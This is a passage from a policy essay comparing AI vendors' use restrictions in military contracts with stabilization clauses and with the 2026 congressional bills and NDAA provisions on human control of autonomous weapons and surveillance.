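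In 2011 John Ruggie, the UN special representative for whom Shemberg had worked, presented ten Principles for Responsible Contracts to the UN Human Rights Council. Under the fourth, stabilization clauses are acceptable only if they do not interfere with a state's good-faith, non-discriminatory efforts to meet its human-rights obligations. Under the OECD's 2020 principles for durable extractive contracts, companies should comply with good-faith changes in non-tax regulation and treat the expense like any other project cost. At a tax rate of 30%, the mine in the example could deduct its $30 million and pay $9 million less tax, so the state would bear $9 million of the cost of its dust rule instead of all of it. Neither set of principles is binding.

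### Elected officials and vendors

In the AI dispute, the objection is about who controls the use of force. Hegseth's position that the Pentagon alone sets the rules for its use of AI has a serious democratic argument behind it. Voters can remove a president and Congress can refuse to fund a weapon, but neither can remove the head of Anthropic. A commander, unlike the company that wrote the condition, also answers under military law for a strike that goes wrong or for soldiers who die because one came too late.

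A defense official told Reuters that overly strict limits in AI contracts could "threaten military missions", according to WCBM, a Baltimore radio station. The official wanted flexible access to AI because of China, Russia and how fast drone warfare is changing.

Vendors can reply that a seller may choose what it sells. A company that makes only hunting rifles has not set a country's policy on machine guns. Anthropic's case was also partly about product quality. It refused "all lawful use" on the ground that the technology was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, according to Townhall's *The Curse of Being a Historian* (2026). A crane maker makes the same kind of judgment when it rates a crane for ten tonnes, and the rating does not give it control of the building site.

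A vendor can't justify a ban on mass surveillance by reliability, though, because a model may be very good at it. The vendor has to argue instead that a restriction can protect rights where the law has fallen behind the technology. Congress did not weigh bulk analysis by AI and decide to allow it when it passed the main surveillance statutes, so a vendor that refuses to take part is not overruling a choice Congress made. If a vendor used the same argument to refuse work that Congress had debated and plainly authorized, the democratic objection would be much stronger.

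Public opinion gives vendors some support on weapons. In a poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, 75% of Americans agreed that decisions to use lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment and not be left entirely to AI. Vice President JD Vance has said humans, not machines, must make life-and-death decisions. But few people would choose to leave such decisions "entirely" to AI, and neither the poll nor Vance's remark settles whether a person must approve each strike.

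Vendors also reply that a customer who dislikes the terms can buy elsewhere. This answer works well while several suppliers offer comparable models, but if the customer can buy elsewhere, the restriction may do little for the people it is meant to protect. According to Tillipman, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that at least one rival, which he assumed would be xAI, would effectively tell the government "We'll do whatever you want". If he is right, elected officials can still get what they want when one vendor refuses, and an unsupervised strike can still happen. If every capable vendor refused, the strike might not happen, but a handful of companies would in effect have set military policy.

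### When the clause holds the state to a stricter standard

Much of the investment-law objection does not apply to AI. The miners in the example suffer because their employer is exempt from a law that would protect them, whereas an AI use restriction exempts nobody and commits the state to treating people more carefully than the law requires.

The UN principle on stabilization clauses protects a state's good-faith efforts to meet its human-rights obligations. A department that drops a requirement for human judgment in order to deploy weapons faster is not usually making such an effort, so a contract that keeps the requirement does not violate the principle.

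A restriction could still hinder efforts to protect people. A ban on engaging targets without approval might stop a system from intercepting missiles aimed at a city, and a ban on tracking Americans might slow the search for a kidnapped child. A vendor could use the pipeline company's method and promise not to enforce its restriction in cases like these. It would have to list the cases, because a general exception for measures that protect life would cover almost anything a defense department does.

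The democratic part of the objection still applies, because a government elected to loosen the rules is bound by its predecessor's promise, whether that promise protects a mine or civilians. How much this matters depends on how long the commitment lasts and how easily the government can end it. Governments routinely leave their successors with contracts for warships that take a decade to build. A two-year restriction on one product is a much smaller burden, and the department can end it by terminating the contract. The objection would be much more serious if the department signed for 15 years with the only supplier of a model it could not do without.

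### The bills of 2026

Lawmakers could avoid this argument by writing the limits themselves, and senators introduced proposals to do so in May and June 2026. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares them. Three of the proposals differ widely in how they treat exceptions.

| Bill and sponsors | Main rules | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin) | Bans AI for launching nuclear weapons, for certain domestic surveillance, and for lethal autonomous force without appropriate human judgment | The Secretary may waive the ban on autonomous force in "extraordinary circumstances" if the system makes no more errors than human operators |
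| RAIDA Act (Coons and Reed) | Requires testing and sorts systems by how much human judgment they need | Exempts some systems, including continuously supervised weapons that the Secretary finds "safer and more reliable", if Congress is told and does not object |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand) | Requires senior approval and notice to Congress for the riskiest uses | Notice can come later if immediate disclosure would endanger national security |

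Gillibrand's bill is the strictest of the three on autonomous weapons. It would bar most fully autonomous ones, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*, and the Secretary would have to petition Congress to field them, according to *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI — sort of*. The argument for a waiver is that some machines may eventually make fewer mistakes than people. But Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) says some decisions must stay under human control "regardless of the merits" of an AI system. That reasoning fits the Act's treatment of nuclear launches better than its treatment of autonomous weapons, where the waiver depends on the machine's error rate.

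According to Gizmodo, Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act would give a human commander the final say over what autonomous weapons do. Its detailed provisions would require the department to name a commander who is accountable for each engagement "or class of engagements", so one officer could answer for a whole series of attacks without approving each one. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* would require commanders and operators to understand the setting in which a weapon operates, and the department to keep records of its targeting decisions. In July, Representatives Beyer and Barrett proposed a bipartisan bill to put human oversight of AI weapons into federal law, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

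### The Senate committee's text

Standalone bills like these seldom become law, but the annual defense authorization act usually does. The Senate Armed Services Committee put a version of the proposals into its draft of the act for fiscal 2027. According to the Arms Control Association, the text mostly follows the Coons-Reed bill, with substantial parts of Kelly's, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

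Section 1647 would require the department to design and use its autonomous weapons and targeting AI so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The section defines this more precisely than Directive 3000.09 defines "appropriate levels of human judgment". People would have to be able to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate" a system's use of force, make sure it complies with the law, and understand the situation it operates in. The systems would have to record how they selected their targets. Operators would train to question and override the AI's recommendations, and the department would keep a central record of failures and near misses. Section 1653 would require the Secretary to issue regulations that keep an accountable human chain of command over every weapon.

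Just Security finds the same three prohibitions in the text as in Slotkin's bill, without Slotkin's waiver. Even so, the text does not require a human in the loop, meaning a person who approves each strike. A human on the loop, such as an officer who watches a drone swarm on a screen and can call it off, is able to supervise and terminate the attack even if the drones choose every target. The Arms Control Association reads the text as largely endorsing lethal autonomous weapons and calls the text's protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in other Democratic proposals. A vendor that wanted a person to approve every engagement would still need to ask for this in its contract.

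The Senate text also does not directly address the directive's existing waiver for urgent military need, as Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the research group LawAI. A department cannot use its own policy to excuse itself from a statute, so the waiver should not override the three prohibitions. But it might still apply to the reviews that weapons must pass before development and fielding. The Senate text would write that review process into law, and officials could argue that Congress meant to adopt the waiver with it.

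Section 1524 of the House bill orders the department to update its policy on autonomous weapons within a year and lists subjects the update must cover, including human responsibility, testing and human intervention. The department would decide what to require on each. But the House version is broader than the current directive in one respect, because it also covers AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force, which would include a language model that ranks targets at headquarters.

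Both versions met opposition. The House rejected the terms for debating its bill by 198 votes to 224 on 30 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). It passed the bill on 22 July, as House Speaker Mike Johnson's *House Republicans Are Rebuilding the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) announced. The vote was 216 to 212, largely on party lines, according to Williams's *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (2026). In the Senate, a motion to begin considering the committee's bill won 50 votes to 46 on 14 July, short of the 60 it needed.

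The Senate had not passed a version by mid-October, and on 22 October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) was still urging Congress to include limits in the final act. It is unconfirmed whether the Senate has voted since. After a Senate vote, the two chambers would have to agree on a single text, usually in December or January, and could change or drop the sections on human control. Congress has finished the act an average of 45 days after the fiscal year begins on 1 October, so delay alone is not a sign of failure.

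### Contract and statute compared

Suppose Congress enacted a stronger rule than the committee's, barring military units from using AI to engage a target unless a person has approved that engagement. If a vendor's contract contained the same rule as a standalone prohibition, the statute and the contract would hold up differently if the law later changed.

| Event | Contract | Statute |
|---|---|---|
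| The department revises Directive 3000.09 | The rule still applies | The rule still applies |
| The department replaces the vendor | The rule ends with the contract | The rule applies to the new vendor's model |
| The Secretary wants an exception | The vendor must agree | The Secretary can grant one if the statute includes a waiver |
| A later Congress repeals the statute | The rule still applies, unless Congress also overrides the contract | The rule ends |
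| A unit breaks the rule | The vendor may claim damages, if it finds out | Congress can investigate or withhold money |

The main advantage of a statute, shown in the second row, is that every model comes with the same limit, so a vendor that insists on human approval no longer loses the sale to one that will agree to anything. The rule's reach still depends on how Congress defines it. For instance, a rule for the Defense Department would not cover the Central Intelligence Agency or the border police.

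A limit set by statute is also harder for the next president to remove. The Biden administration's National Security Memorandum-25 came with a framework that prohibited some uses of AI and required extra scrutiny for others. The memorandum that replaced it in June 2026 has no such framework, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). If Congress had enacted the prohibitions, Trump could not have removed them by issuing a new memorandum.

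Congress can repeal a human-approval rule after enacting it. The obstacles that held up the Senate bill in July would then protect the rule, because its opponents would need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. But lawmakers are reluctant to vote down the annual defense act, so a repeal could pass as one of the hundreds of paragraphs in it.

Basumallik and colleagues suggest that if Congress chooses detailed rules, it could have them expire after one or two years, so that it has to revisit them as the technology changes. This is sensible for testing standards, which may go out of date quickly, but not for a rule meant to last, because the rule would lapse if Congress did nothing. With a two-year limit, the statute would lock in human approval for no longer than Anthropic's original agreement with the Pentagon would have.

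Waivers are the more common way around a statute. So far, Congress has mainly required the Pentagon to report exceptions to its autonomy policy. A 2024 provision requires annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons the department approves and deploys. The fiscal 2026 act also requires the department to notify the defense committees in writing within 30 days of waiving the autonomy directive, and to state its reasons, the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues note that the department need not send another notice if the waiver runs longer than expected. Neither provision lets the committees stop a waiver. A contract is stronger on this point because no official can excuse the department from its promise without the vendor's agreement, although the department can still terminate the contract.

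Enforcement is uncertain under both a statute and a contract. If a military unit broke a statute on the use of force, a vendor ordinarily could not sue, and judges would be reluctant to hear such a case from anyone. Congress has better tools, including hearings and control of the budget, but it has to learn of the breach and care enough to act. A vendor could get some of the benefits of both by having the government promise in the contract to follow the statutory rule as it stands on a stated date. The vendor would then have its own claim if the government broke the rule, and the promise would stay in force until the contract ended, even if Congress repealed the statute.

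### Procurement in place of legislation

Tillipman argues that the government is using contracts to answer questions that belong to public law. A contract between one agency and one company lacks the public deliberation, democratic accountability and durability of a statute. Tillipman's main example is the March amendment to OpenAI's surveillance terms, which followed an open letter from employees and a customer boycott. Altman announced the new wording on social media, and no legislature or court had reviewed it. The administration is also cutting back the ordinary procurement rules, so more depends on what each vendor can negotiate.

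Congress also does some of its work in private, which slightly weakens the contrast with contracts. The Senate committee debated its defense bill behind closed doors, according to the Congressional Research Service. But it then published the full text with a report, and any senator can propose amendments. Outsiders have seen only extracts of OpenAI's contract.

Tillipman is right that a general rule on lethal force or domestic surveillance should come from Congress. That doesn't mean vendors should drop their restrictions until Congress acts, because the department would then set the rule itself in the meantime. A greater worry is that contracts may reduce the pressure on lawmakers to act, if they assume the companies have dealt with the problem, though in 2026 the opposite seems to have happened. When Schiff introduced the HALO Act, he said "the past few months" had shown an urgent need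 for guardrails. The Arms Control Association links the wave of bills to unease about the administration's changes to AI policy, including its demand for "any lawful use".

A vendor that accepts Tillipman's argument could write its restriction to end when Congress enacts a rule at least as strict. The case is harder if Congress openly debates requiring human approval and decides against it, because the vendor could no longer argue that the law had merely fallen behind. It would still be entitled to hold the government to the agreed restriction until the contract expired, and to decline to sign another.
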